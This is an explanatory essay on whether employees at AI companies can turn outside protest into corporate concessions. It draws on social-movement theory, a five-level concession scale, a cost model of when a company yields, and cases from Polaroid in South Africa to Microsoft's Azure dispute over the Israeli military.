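# Employee activism inside AI companies as a channel for concessions

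## What would it mean for employees to be a company's channel for concessions?

Suppose protesters have spent a month outside an AI company's offices over a military contract, and customers have begun to cancel. An engineer meets with an executive and proposes keeping the contract but amending it to rule out two uses. The executive can accept this proposal without negotiating with the protesters.

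Employee activism is an attempt by a company's employees to change its conduct on something beyond their own pay and hours. In AI companies it became widely known in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. It was still going on in 2026, in disputes over Pentagon contracts at OpenAI and Google. One theory is that a company under attack might make concessions to its employees because its executives cannot bring themselves to make them to the attackers. In this theory, a concession is a change in a company's conduct, rules or commitments that it would not have made without pressure.

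The theory comes from the study of social movements, where the moderates are usually separate organisations with their own members and money. Employees are paid by the company they want to change, so applying the theory to them needs some care.

### Radicals who help moderates, and radicals who sink them

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in the 1980s. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he defines it as any benefit or harm that radicals' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. The definition includes third parties outside the movement because their sense of what is legitimate determines which groups are "moderate" and which are "radical". Their view of a group can therefore change even if the group's own positions don't. White Americans had once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as radical,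 but it became the respectable choice when more militant groups appeared.

Haines's evidence was mostly about money. His 1988 book followed seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and tallied what each received from outsiders such as churches, foundations, unions and the government. According to Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, the whole movement's rose dramatically in the 1960s, and after 1965 the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income. Morgan was not fully persuaded, and for good reason, since 46 percent of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also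 relies on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers to explain why donors turned to moderates, yet neither group is among the seven. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s did favour established organisations in education and law. That fits Haines's conclusion, although a large foundation might well have preferred such organisations even without militant groups.

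Haines's other evidence, on legislation, is thinner but closer to what happens in a company. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis created by militants, and those laws answered demands that the NAACP and the Urban League had been making for years. In an interview in *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism* (Conner and Epstein 2007), the sociologist Doug McAdam similarly says that white leaders became much more willing to meet Martin Luther King once the Black Power movement emerged. This kind of concession requires a moderate partner, meaning a party acceptable to those in power, with specific demands ready, to whom they can concede instead of dealing with radicals. Without one, alarm at the radicals may lead to repression or to no response at all.

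Radicals can also undermine the moderates in their movement. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, list ways this happens: the public writes off the whole movement, sympathetic outsiders back away, fewer people take part, or the authorities crack down on everyone. In their data on 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence, having an armed group fighting alongside did not improve the odds of success. It was associated with lower participation, which was in turn associated with failure. Armed insurgency is very different from a picket at a software company, so this result should not carry much weight here. Their criticism of Haines's method applies more directly. He measured a "process goal" (funding) and treated it as the movement's aim, and a meeting with the chief executive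 is also a process goal.

Survey experiments on the public disagree about whether radicals increase support for moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* finds that they can, even though the moderates in its scenarios never disowned the radicals. Its discussion suggests that disowning them might strengthen the effect, and that opponents might reverse it by persuading the public that the two are one group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which 8,001 French participants read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more support fell for the group and for climate policies, and a more moderate climate group gained no support. Given these mixed results, Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, is generous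 in calling the theory that radicals help moderates "fairly well demonstrated in history".

### What a company pays for

An executive is not a survey respondent, and has a reason to care about radicals that has little to do with how anyone looks by comparison: they cost money. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built a model on this. Two companies face a cooperative activist, who will work with one of them, and a confrontational activist, who will campaign against the other. Each company bids for the cooperative activist by offering to adopt a stronger policy. Let *r* be what the partnership is worth to a company in itself, through expertise or endorsement, and *h* the harm the campaign would do. If the harm is the same for both companies and neither expects favouritism, each offers

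*x* = *r* + *h*

The partner receives its own worth, *r*, plus the damage it spares the company, *h*. If the protests end, *h* drops to zero and the partner has only *r* to bargain with.

The researchers then ran an online experiment in which people played the four roles in a dispute over internet privacy. Offers rose with the threatened harm, as the formula predicts. This is mild support, because the researchers said the experiment was meant to measure behaviour and could not test the theory. Payoffs drove the bidding, and participants' perceptions of the other players had little effect on it. If that holds outside the experiment, the moderate's main asset in a company is the ability to make trouble stop, and seeming reasonable is secondary. Both activists also favoured the company that already had a basic privacy policy, which was more likely to win the partnership despite offering less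 than its rival. Employees who see their own company as the responsible one in the industry could likewise accept smaller concessions from it.

In practice, working with activist groups has protected companies only partly. Walmart gained some protection from confrontational environmentalists after it began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, worked with McDonald's on animal welfare policies for nine years. Baron and colleagues say this shielded the company from public disapproval, but it did not stop the far more extreme Animal Rights Militia from attacking two McDonald's outlets in California in 2004.

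An employee's shield is presumably weaker still. The engineer with the single page does not control the protesters, and her endorsement is worth less than an independent group's because the company pays her. She also starts without two companies bidding for her approval. She does have a good deal of *r*, because she knows which contract clause the customer would tolerate and which safeguard the product team could build by spring. She may also have some *h*, if losing her and her colleagues would hurt the company. We can only tell from the cases whether that is enough for her to play a role designed for an outside organisation.

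### People who stay and push

Management researchers call employees like her "tempered radicals". Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, use the term for people committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. "Tempered" is a pun on being moderate, having a temper, and being made stronger, as steel is by heating and cooling. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own experience. This evidence is good for describing how such people operate, but with no comparison group it cannot show how often they succeed. Many of the cases concern women in male-dominated workplaces. Others have since applied the idea to quite different employees, such as the municipal data staff in *Ambiguity, Ambivalence, and Activism*, who pursue more radical aims within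 the practical limits of city government.

Tempered radicals pursue small wins, which are limited but complete changes that test how much change the organisation will accept and attract allies for the next attempt. They act locally when an opportunity arises, and they argue in terms insiders already accept. Simmons University's *Tempered Radicalism*, a practitioners' summary by the same two researchers, describes a manager who ended the shouting matches in her executive meetings by objecting that they wasted time. Her colleagues could hardly reject that complaint, and several thanked her for it.

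Another case in the summary shows how hard it can be to tell what employees achieve. Women engineers at a software company learned that administrative assistants, who had worked late to meet a deadline, would get no share of the group bonus. They raised this with senior managers as a matter of basic fairness. The managers agreed, then said they had meant to include the assistants all along. One of the engineers considered it a success that the managers had taken ownership of the policy, and tactically she was probably right. But the more effective a tempered radical is, the more the record will show the change as the executives' own idea.

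Ties outside the organisation matter too. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*, an academic blogger's notes on the full article, explains that strong ties both inside and outside give tempered radicals support and keep them fluent in both languages. Employees acting as a channel for concessions would need to translate in this way. In *Waves of Contention* (2015), a comparison of the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, separate groups do this work. A conservative flank has the links to officials, and moderates connect that flank to the radicals. An employee who carries a protest's demands to management would have to do both jobs.

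Each side can suspect the tempered radical of hypocrisy, and people who avoid identifying closely with either camp often end up isolated, more so as they rise. Small wins can be slow, and someone who takes whatever opportunity comes along may lose sight of the original problem, as Glessmer also reports. Critics can also be gradually co-opted. Simmons University's summary observes that women who work hard to become insiders may grow less likely to use that standing to push for broader change. Employees run this risk with their employer, who is their main source of income, and outside moderates run it with their donors. *The Price of Civil Rights* attributes the NAACP's shift after 1930 from campaigning against racial violence to campaigning on education to the influence of its biggest funder, the Garland Fund.

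The standard account of the choice between staying and leaving is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes exit, meaning quitting an organisation or switching to a competitor's product, from voice, meaning agitating for change from within. Exit is forceful but doesn't explain what is wrong. In Lowenstein's (2025) example, a customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked sends a clear message that she may ignore, while one who stops coming leaves the owner guessing. People can try voice first and leave afterwards, but they can't use voice once they have left. Easy exit weakens voice because the most mobile members go before they have argued. Loyalty has the opposite effect because it makes leaving harder. Zhang, reviewing the book, stresses that Hirschman's loyalty is a calculated belief that the organisation will get more right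 than wrong over time. An engineer with a standing offer from a rival company can therefore make a serious threat to leave, but she also has less reason to stay and argue.

### Other insiders

Employee activists are easy to confuse with other people who push from inside.

- **Whistleblowers** take information out of the company, to a regulator, a court or a journalist. Their power lies in what they disclose, and some laws protect them for it. An activist may disclose nothing at all and simply ask for a different decision.
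- **Trade unions** have a recognised right to bargain, at least where the law grants it and enough workers sign up, and they can end with a signed contract. Their usual subjects are pay and conditions. Most employee activists in AI companies have had no such standing, so executives can decline to answer them.
- **In-house safety teams** raise objections because the company hired them to. They have budgets and reporting lines, which the company can also take away.

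One person can hold several of these roles, and people under strain often move from one to another, as when a safety researcher signs a petition after their warnings have had no effect. If the researcher then resigns, they may be able to speak more freely and get more press attention, but they can no longer quietly agree on changes with an executive as a colleague.

### Ranking what a company gives

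Companies under pressure make very different concessions, and newspapers tend to report all of them as victories. A five-level scale, from weakest to strongest, helps distinguish them. The examples for the first, third and fourth levels come from Baron and colleagues, and the example for the second comes from Conner and Epstein. None of the five examples depended on employee activists.

| Level | Concession | Example |
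|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement | Burger King says it is committed to open dialogue with PETA. |
| 2 | An internal procedure | The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, sets up a risk evaluation committee after press exposure of its land dealings. |
| 3 | A single decision | Staples stops buying from a paper supplier that faces accusations of deforestation in Indonesia. |
| 4 | A standing policy | Citigroup and three other banks adopt the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they finance. |
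| 5 | A commitment that outsiders can enforce | An employer signs a collective agreement that the union can take to arbitration or court. |

The levels rank concessions by how hard it is for the company to back out, not by how much good they do. A single cancelled project can matter more than a little-read policy. Some cases fall between levels. Staples later resumed buying from the supplier after the supplier pledged to protect forests, and Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge. Greenpeace could publicise a breach but had no obvious way to compel compliance, so the arrangement falls between an ordinary policy and level five.

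For employees to be the channel, four things have to happen in order. First, outside pressure from protesters, customers, journalists, lawmakers or courts hurts the company. Second, employees turn that pressure into a proposal the company could carry out. Third, executives respond to the proposal. Fourth, the concession lasts after the pressure has eased. An employee campaign can also start inside the company, as it did at Polaroid in 1970, when workers began the campaign over the company's business in South Africa and called for a public boycott.

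Any link can fail, and a company can make the same concession without pressure from employees. In the model above, a company that wins no partner concedes to the campaign by an amount equal to the harm, so a concession that follows an outside protest and an employee petition may be due entirely to the protest. Executives may have wanted the change already, or may thank their staff in public because that is less embarrassing than admitting that a boycott worked. Better evidence of employee influence would be a demand that employees put in writing before the company acted and whose specific wording appears in the concession, or a rival company that faced similar pressure with a less active workforce and conceded less.

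The last link looks the weakest in theory. If a company made the concession because of *h*, it has little reason to keep it after *h* is gone, unless the concession is high enough on the scale to be awkward to withdraw or the people who asked for it still work there and are still willing to object.

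## How have employees carried outside campaigns into other companies?

Employees took up outside causes against their own companies long before AI companies existed. Staff did so at Polaroid in 1970 and at Microsoft in 2024, and both companies fired some of them. Between those disputes, gay and lesbian employees at large American companies won health insurance for their partners, mostly without a public fight. In the German drug industry of the 1980s, by contrast, staff wanted nothing to do with the protesters, and several of the companies changed course anyway.

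The levels in the table are those of the concession scale, from a statement (1) to a commitment that outsiders can enforce (5).

| Case | Main demand | What the companies did | Level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid in South Africa | Leave the country | Banned sales to the government in 1971, then left in 1977 | 4 | 3 months, then 7 years |
| Partner benefits in US companies | The same benefits for same-sex partners as for spouses | Changed their benefits rules | 4 | About 2 years at Lotus, some 15 years for half of the Fortune 500 |
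| German drug companies | Stop genetic engineering | Moved investment abroad or into other products | 3 | About 5 years |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military | Cut all ties | Disabled some services and changed review procedures | 3 and 2 | About 16 months |

### Polaroid and the passbooks

In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist, and Ken Williams, a photographer, saw an identity card on a bulletin board at Polaroid's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The card had a colleague's face, but an African name and a reference to South Africa. Jones retells the story in the *Boston Art Review* from a recording of Hunter.

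Polaroid's ID-2 machine took two colour photographs and produced a plastic identity card in 30 seconds. According to *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an article in the left-wing scientists' magazine Science for the People, the company had been working since 1966 to install it in South Africa. The government there used it for the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry or face prison.

Hunter and Williams, who were both Black, founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* dates its three demands to 8 October 1970. The group wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa completely, declare its position on apartheid in both the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. The group said in a leaflet that Polaroid had refused to meet with it. On 27 October, it called for a worldwide boycott.

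Unlike tempered radicals, Hunter and Williams made all their demands at once and in public, and their third demand would have required Polaroid, an American company, to fund groups at war with the South African state. But Polaroid was a vulnerable target because its founder, Edwin Land, wanted it to look progressive. The company had increased its hiring of Black workers after the murder of Martin Luther King, and by 1971 they made up 10 percent of its workforce, according to Moya Magazine's *The Labour of Solidarity*.

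Polaroid first responded by watching and threatening the workers and denying the charge, according to Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers. It then sent a small group of Black and white employees to South Africa to investigate, and in January 1971 it bought newspaper advertisements announcing what became known as the Polaroid Experiment. The historian Eric Morgan follows the episode in *The World Is Watching* (2006). Polaroid would stay in the country but stop selling to its government. Its local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would improve pay and training for Black staff, and Polaroid would give money to Black education. In February the company fired Hunter.

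Polaroid chose its own moderate partner. The employees it sent abroad were acceptable to management, came back with proposals the company could carry out, and had no connection to the boycott. This is a weakness in any plan for employees to act as the channel for concessions, because a company can appoint its own moderates, who will ask for less.

The ban on government sales was a standing policy (level four), and it failed. Polaroid relied on its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, to obey the ban, and for years nobody outside the distributor could see whether it did. In November 1977 the *Boston Globe* reported that Frank & Hirsch had been secretly selling to the government, and Polaroid ended the relationship. Democracy Now! (2013) also dates Polaroid's withdrawal from South Africa to that year. Polaroid left early by American standards. *What Is Ethical?*, a Facing History & Ourselves teaching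 case on the dispute, counts 312 American companies doing business in South Africa in 1977.

The 1971 programme came three months after the employees' demands and would hardly have existed without them. It is harder to credit them with the withdrawal, because by 1977 the Soweto uprising had made doing business in South Africa far more embarrassing, and the country was a small market for Polaroid anyway. The best argument for their influence is indirect. Polaroid had made a public promise because of them, so the *Globe* could report that the company had broken it. Many companies that had made no promises sold to the same government that year without making the news.

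### Health insurance for same-sex partners

In the 1980s, American companies' health plans usually covered employees' spouses, but no state allowed gay couples to marry. Gay and lesbian employees therefore asked for the same cover for unmarried partners, known as "domestic-partner benefits". Three lesbian employees at Lotus, a software company, asked management for these benefits in 1989, and in 1991 Lotus became one of the first large American companies to agree. By 2006, about half of the Fortune 500 offered them.

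For *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), the sociologist Nicole Raeburn surveyed nearly a hundred companies, some with networks of gay and lesbian employees and some without, and interviewed human resources executives and activists. She found that most early adopters of equal benefits had acted after such a network pressed them. The networks made a moral argument, but they also argued that equal benefits would help the company recruit and keep good people. This second argument follows the tempered radical's method of using reasons that insiders already accept. Because Raeburn included companies without networks, her evidence is better than a collection of success stories, though employees may have found it easier to form a network where the company was already inclined to agree.

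Companies also faced outside pressure, both for and against domestic-partner benefits. From 1997 San Francisco required companies with city contracts to treat employees' domestic partners and spouses equally. That same year the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, called for a boycott of Disney, partly because Disney had adopted the benefits.

*The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), by Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford, traces how a controversial policy, domestic partner benefits, became ordinary among Fortune 500 companies between 1990 and 2005. It separates companies known for giving in to activists from companies known for resisting them. The first group adopted the benefits early, under pressure from employees. Their example did little to persuade other companies, whose executives could attribute it to soft management. When a company known for resisting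 activists adopted the benefits, mainstream companies were much more likely to follow. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose anti-communist record allowed him to visit China in 1972 without being suspected of communist sympathies.

This means the company that employees can persuade most easily may be the least useful one to persuade. Timing also matters. *Movement-Led Institutional Change*, a 2018 study of the same benefits, argues that the uncertainty facing decision makers changes as a contested practice spreads, and that different people and networks can influence them at different stages. This fits well with Briscoe and Safford. An executive in 1991 might have worried about a customer backlash and wanted to hear from staff who understood the issue. By 2003 the same executive was probably more concerned with what competitors offered.

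Most of the policies lasted, but new management can withdraw a standing policy. When Exxon bought Mobil in 1999, it closed Mobil's domestic-partner benefits to new employees. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler extended the benefits in 2000 together with the United Auto Workers, which bargained for their workers. Those workers had better protection, because a benefit in a union contract comes close to level five.

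#### Does the chief executive's politics matter?

Briscoe, M. K. Chin and Donald Hambrick tested this on the same movement in *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists* (2014). They scored the politics of Fortune 500 chief executives by their donations to the Democratic and Republican parties, then looked at when employees of each company formed a lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender group between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Employees were more likely to form one under a liberal chief executive, and the association was stronger when the chief executive had more power in the company.

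The study measured whether employees organise in the first place, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that liberal executives give activists what they want. Employees appear to assess their boss and come forward when they expect a hearing. If activists mostly appear at companies that were already likely to listen, their success rate will overstate what activism could do at other companies.

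### German drug companies and the protesters nobody inside supported

In the early 1980s German drug companies were among the leaders in genetic engineering. Ten years later several had fallen behind, and Hoechst, one of the biggest, had an idle $37 million plant in Frankfurt. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) trace much of this to a protest movement. They studied six companies that made up about 80 percent of the research-intensive part of the industry, using 295 newspaper articles, company documents, activists' newsletters and 18 interviews with people on both sides. They stopped at 1990, the year before a federal law on biotechnology plants took effect, to see how the movement affected the companies without the law's help.

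The campaigners were Greens, environmentalists, church groups and feminists. They compared genetic engineering to nuclear power and to Nazi eugenics, and many of them wanted it stopped altogether. By the usual measures they failed. Consumers never boycotted the products, the main shareholders defeated activist resolutions, and the law that passed allowed most of what the movement opposed. The companies' public relations departments organised the campaign against them. Labour leaders on the works councils, the elected bodies that give German employees a say in company decisions, saw the activists as a threat to jobs.

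Still, Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, that year, and BASF put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston.

Weber and colleagues identify three ways in which the protest got into decisions that nobody thought they were making under protest.

Some executives and scientists who would naturally have championed biotechnology found it a liability to their standing, and they could decide the fight wasn't worth it without agreeing with the activists. A former head of research said that scientists sent to an American laboratory came home unwilling to work on biotechnology in Germany, and that some did not tell their children what they did because teachers would criticise them.

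Each big company had executives who wanted to spend the money on something else. Managers of chemical divisions, who competed with the drug division for investment, could now cite public hostility as a business risk. That hostility also gave older chemists who feared losing ground to molecular biologists a respectable reason for doubt.

Activists delayed permits by handing residents ready-made objection forms and taking companies to court. One executive told Weber and colleagues that, as a rule of thumb, launching a drug a year late cuts its total return by 30 percent, while overspending by 50 percent cuts it by 10 percent on development and 15 percent on production. Boehringer Mannheim got approval to expand its plant in conservative Bavaria in a few months, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt.

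The same movement therefore affected companies very differently. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim made little besides drugs, so their executives regarded biotechnology as the company's future and compared biotechnology projects with each other. At Hoechst, Bayer and BASF, biotechnology had to compete with chemicals that promised a return within two or three years. The drug specialists launched new biotechnology products through the 1990s, while the diversified companies mostly did not.

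Six companies are too few to tell which difference mattered most. The two Boehringers were specialists, but they were also in quieter places, and activists targeted them less. Schering, in Berlin, is the most helpful case because activists there were strong. It held back from biotechnology until 1989, when new managers committed it to pharmaceuticals, and it then succeeded. But it did so by getting around the protesters too, buying two American companies and having a competitor in the south-west make one of its main products.

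In the bidding model, a company with no partner concedes in proportion to the harm. The German companies did change in rough proportion to the trouble they faced, but they chose the form of the change themselves because nobody inside was asking for anything specific. The cheapest option was to move the work to California, where the genetic engineering that campaigners considered unsafe or immoral continued. An insider with a specific proposal, such as one on containment, might have turned the same pressure into something closer to what the campaigners wanted. This is a guess, since the study mentions no such person.

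The protest worked best where some executives already wanted to spend the money elsewhere. Employees who bring a cause to management may therefore do better to find an executive who already dislikes the project than to try to change a supporter's mind.

### Microsoft and No Azure for Apartheid

No Azure for Apartheid is a campaign by Microsoft employees, former employees and outside activists against the company's business with the Israeli military. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rents out storage, computing and AI services. The campaign was protesting outside a company conference by May 2024.

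On 24 October 2024 two of its members, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, held a lunchtime vigil at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired them by phone that evening. The company said it had acted under internal policy and declined to give details (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*). Mohamed, who is Egyptian, then had two months to find an employer that would take over his work visa or face deportation. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American tech worker-organisers for *The Future of Tech Labor* and note that many foreign staff are in that position. They also describe retaliation against organisers as increasingly common, a claim that rests on earlier research, since their own interviews cannot measure a trend.

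The campaign's first visible result was a denial, issued on 15 May 2025. Microsoft (2025) said it had heard concerns from employees and the public, interviewed dozens of staff, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The statement is level one at most on the concession scale. Later that month an engineer interrupted the chief executive, Satya Nadella, during a speech at the company's annual conference.

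Shareholders also asked the company to report on whether its checks could detect customers using its technology for human rights abuses. *Risky Business*, a briefing for investors, describes the proposal, which 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares filed on 1 July. The briefing presents it as a way to protect the value of their shares.

#### What changed in August

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes a customised area of Azure where the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. By July the army had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, roughly 200 million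 hours of audio, although the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the recordings had helped plan air strikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives.

Within nine days, on 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and pointed out that its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use.

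The protests then became more militant. Employees, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at headquarters, and on 26 August seven people occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and livestreamed the occupation. Police arrested all seven, two of whom were current employees, according to TechCentral. Microsoft fired those two the next day for "serious breaches of company policies", and Dawn reports that it also fired two others who had joined the encampment.

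On 25 September Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He cited the *Guardian*'s allegations and the principle that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting and acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, but he did not mention the campaign, the sit-in or the people he had fired.

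#### Did the employees cause it?

A year later, Nasr told a local television station that the cut-off was "validation that direct action works, that escalation works". The cut-off came a month after the sit-in, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

The order of events counts against him. The company had opened its review before the encampment and the sit-in, and it had responded to more than a year of earlier protest only by saying that nothing was wrong. O'Brien reports that Google fired more than 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract. Its employees had been at least as militant, but no newspaper had published comparable evidence of a customer breaking Google's rules.

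The rules mattered because they let Microsoft act without changing its position. The law mattered too. +972 Magazine quotes a 2022 opinion in which Israel's justice ministry warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting these services, and the data was in the Netherlands. Acting also cost Microsoft little. It had estimated internally that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, less than a tenth of one percent of its revenue.

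Insiders contributed to the investigation, which drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked internal Microsoft documents. Whoever leaked the documents was acting as a whistleblower and may have had nothing to do with No Azure for Apartheid, but the leak did more to move the company than the petitions or the occupation. The campaign may still have helped by making the subject newsworthy and giving worried colleagues a reason to talk to reporters, but this can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public record.

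Smith said the *Guardian* had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not see, because it does not look at customers' data. But the evidence Covington then found came from Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft already had those records during its May review, and it seems to have looked harder after the newspaper told it where to look.

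#### What has happened since

The cut-off has lasted, but it was narrow. Lawfare cites Israeli news reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the move and backed up its data first. In June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It reported that Covington's findings had not changed, the services were still off, and Microsoft was still selling the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It also noted press reports that the ministry had planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If the ministry did so, the cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but had little practical effect on the surveillance itself.

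Microsoft also announced five procedural changes:

- stricter checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable-use policies when circumstances change;
- more guidance for staff on those policies;
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish.

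The reporting channel comes closest to a concession to employees as such, and it is a level-two concession. By offering it, the company accepts that staff may notice misuse first. The channel also turns a collective demand into individual, confidential reports to a team that management controls and that has no duty to answer the public.

In a letter on 7 May 2026, Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation and suspend business tied to serious abuses. EFF, a digital rights organisation that signed the letter, says reports soon followed that Microsoft had fired the general manager of its Israeli business, and complains that the public has to infer the connection to the investigation. In July shareholders tried again with a new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group in Seattle. They stressed that the *Guardian*,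 not Microsoft's own human rights checks, had found the misuse. In August 2026 No Azure for Apartheid was still demanding that Microsoft cut all ties to the Israeli military.

### Why companies answer someone else

Polaroid and Microsoft each refused its activist employees' demand, fired some of the people who had made it, and then changed its conduct on its own terms. Polaroid presented its programme as the result of its employees' visit to South Africa, and Microsoft presented its decision as the enforcement of existing rules after a law firm's inquiry. In both cases, management responded to a party it found acceptable rather than to the employees who had started the campaign.

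Executives have sensible reasons to credit a newspaper or a rule for a concession. Openly giving in to people who have occupied an office shows everyone else with a grievance that occupying offices works, and Nasr drew that conclusion even though Microsoft took care not to suggest it. Crediting something else also keeps any influence the employees had out of the record.

The theory of the radical flank effect suggests that moderate employees at both companies would have benefited from the radicals' pressure, but neither record contains an obvious group that did. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have brought Smith a short list of services to switch off in August 2025, so the concession matched the scope of the *Guardian*'s story. It covered one unit and one kind of surveillance and did not affect the ministry's other contracts.

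Gay and lesbian employee networks did act as moderates, and companies dealt with them directly and rarely punished them. They asked for specific, cheap benefits that married colleagues already received. Their demand also concerned how the company treated its own staff, which managers expect employees to raise. The staff who objected to passbooks and phone surveillance were telling their company which customers to serve. AI employees who object to a military contract are doing the same, so Polaroid and Microsoft are better guides to the response they can expect.

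## What gives AI employees bargaining power, and what takes it away?

Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, quotes a researcher who thought that employees' leverage over Google had never been very direct. It had always worked, the researcher said, by making a controversial project cost the company more than it was worth. That idea fits into a simple rule. A company yields when

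Σ(*p* × *L*) + *C* > *P* + *q* × *G*

The left side is the cost of refusing. For each employee, *p* is the added chance of leaving because the company refused, and *L* is what the departure would cost. Σ adds up *p* × *L* for all employees. Only the added chance counts, so an engineer who already planned to leave adds nothing to this sum by signing a petition. *C* is the cost of outside pressure, called *h* in the bidding model. The right side is the cost of yielding. *P* is the profit the company would give up, *G* is the damage that a government or a rival could do in return, and *q* is the chance that they do it.

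### A worked example

Suppose 600 employees sign a letter against a military contract, and a research leader the company could not replace makes it known that she agrees with them. The figure is illustrative.

| Choice | Item | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Signatories leave | 600 × 2% × $2m | $24m |
| Refuse | The research leader leaves | 10% × $1bn | $100m |
| Refuse | Customers leave | | $200m |
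| Yield | Lost profit | | $40m |
| Yield | Government penalty | 5% × $5bn | $250m |

Without the customer boycott, refusing costs the company $124 million and yielding costs $290 million, so it refuses. The boycott raises the cost of refusing to $324 million, so the company yields. The boycott alone would also have failed, because it would have cost the company only $200 million. Neither the employees nor the boycott alone caused the concession, since it needed both.

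Most of the cost of yielding comes from the risk of a penalty. If executives put that risk at 1 percent instead of 5, yielding would cost $90 million and the employees would win without customers' help. A government can defeat a campaign at one company by punishing another, because the punishment raises executives' estimate of the risk.

The leader counts for as much as 2,500 signatories because losing her would cost the company $1 billion. That figure mostly reflects a delayed model, the colleagues who would follow her out, and whatever a rival would gain by hiring her, rather than her salary. An organiser may therefore do better to spend a month persuading one such person than collecting signatures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, looked for an irreplaceable ally before Google signed its 2026 Pentagon contract.

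A campaign that depends on one person is also easy to break. Suppose the company offers the leader a $20 million bonus for staying two years, and her added chance of leaving falls from 10 percent to 2. Refusing now costs $264 million, including the bonus, so the company refuses after all. Paying the 600 signatories to stay would not have been enough, because refusing would still cost $300 million even if all of them became certain to stay. The leader doesn't have to change her mind about the contract, and the bonus only has to keep her there until the customers' anger fades. Her colleagues may also notice that she has gone quiet and reconsider their own plans.

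The rule leaves out a lot. A team that leaves together does more damage than the same people leaving one at a time, so adding up individual departures understates the damage a well-organised group can do. Executives also have to guess *p*, and they have reason to guess low because signing a letter is easy. They may also accept a loss, either by refusing a petition to discourage the next one or by granting it because they privately agree.

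### Scarce people with a shared culture

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) gives the standard explanation of why AI researchers won several disputes in the 2010s. He covers campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and credits a shortage of people with the right skills and a culture those people shared.

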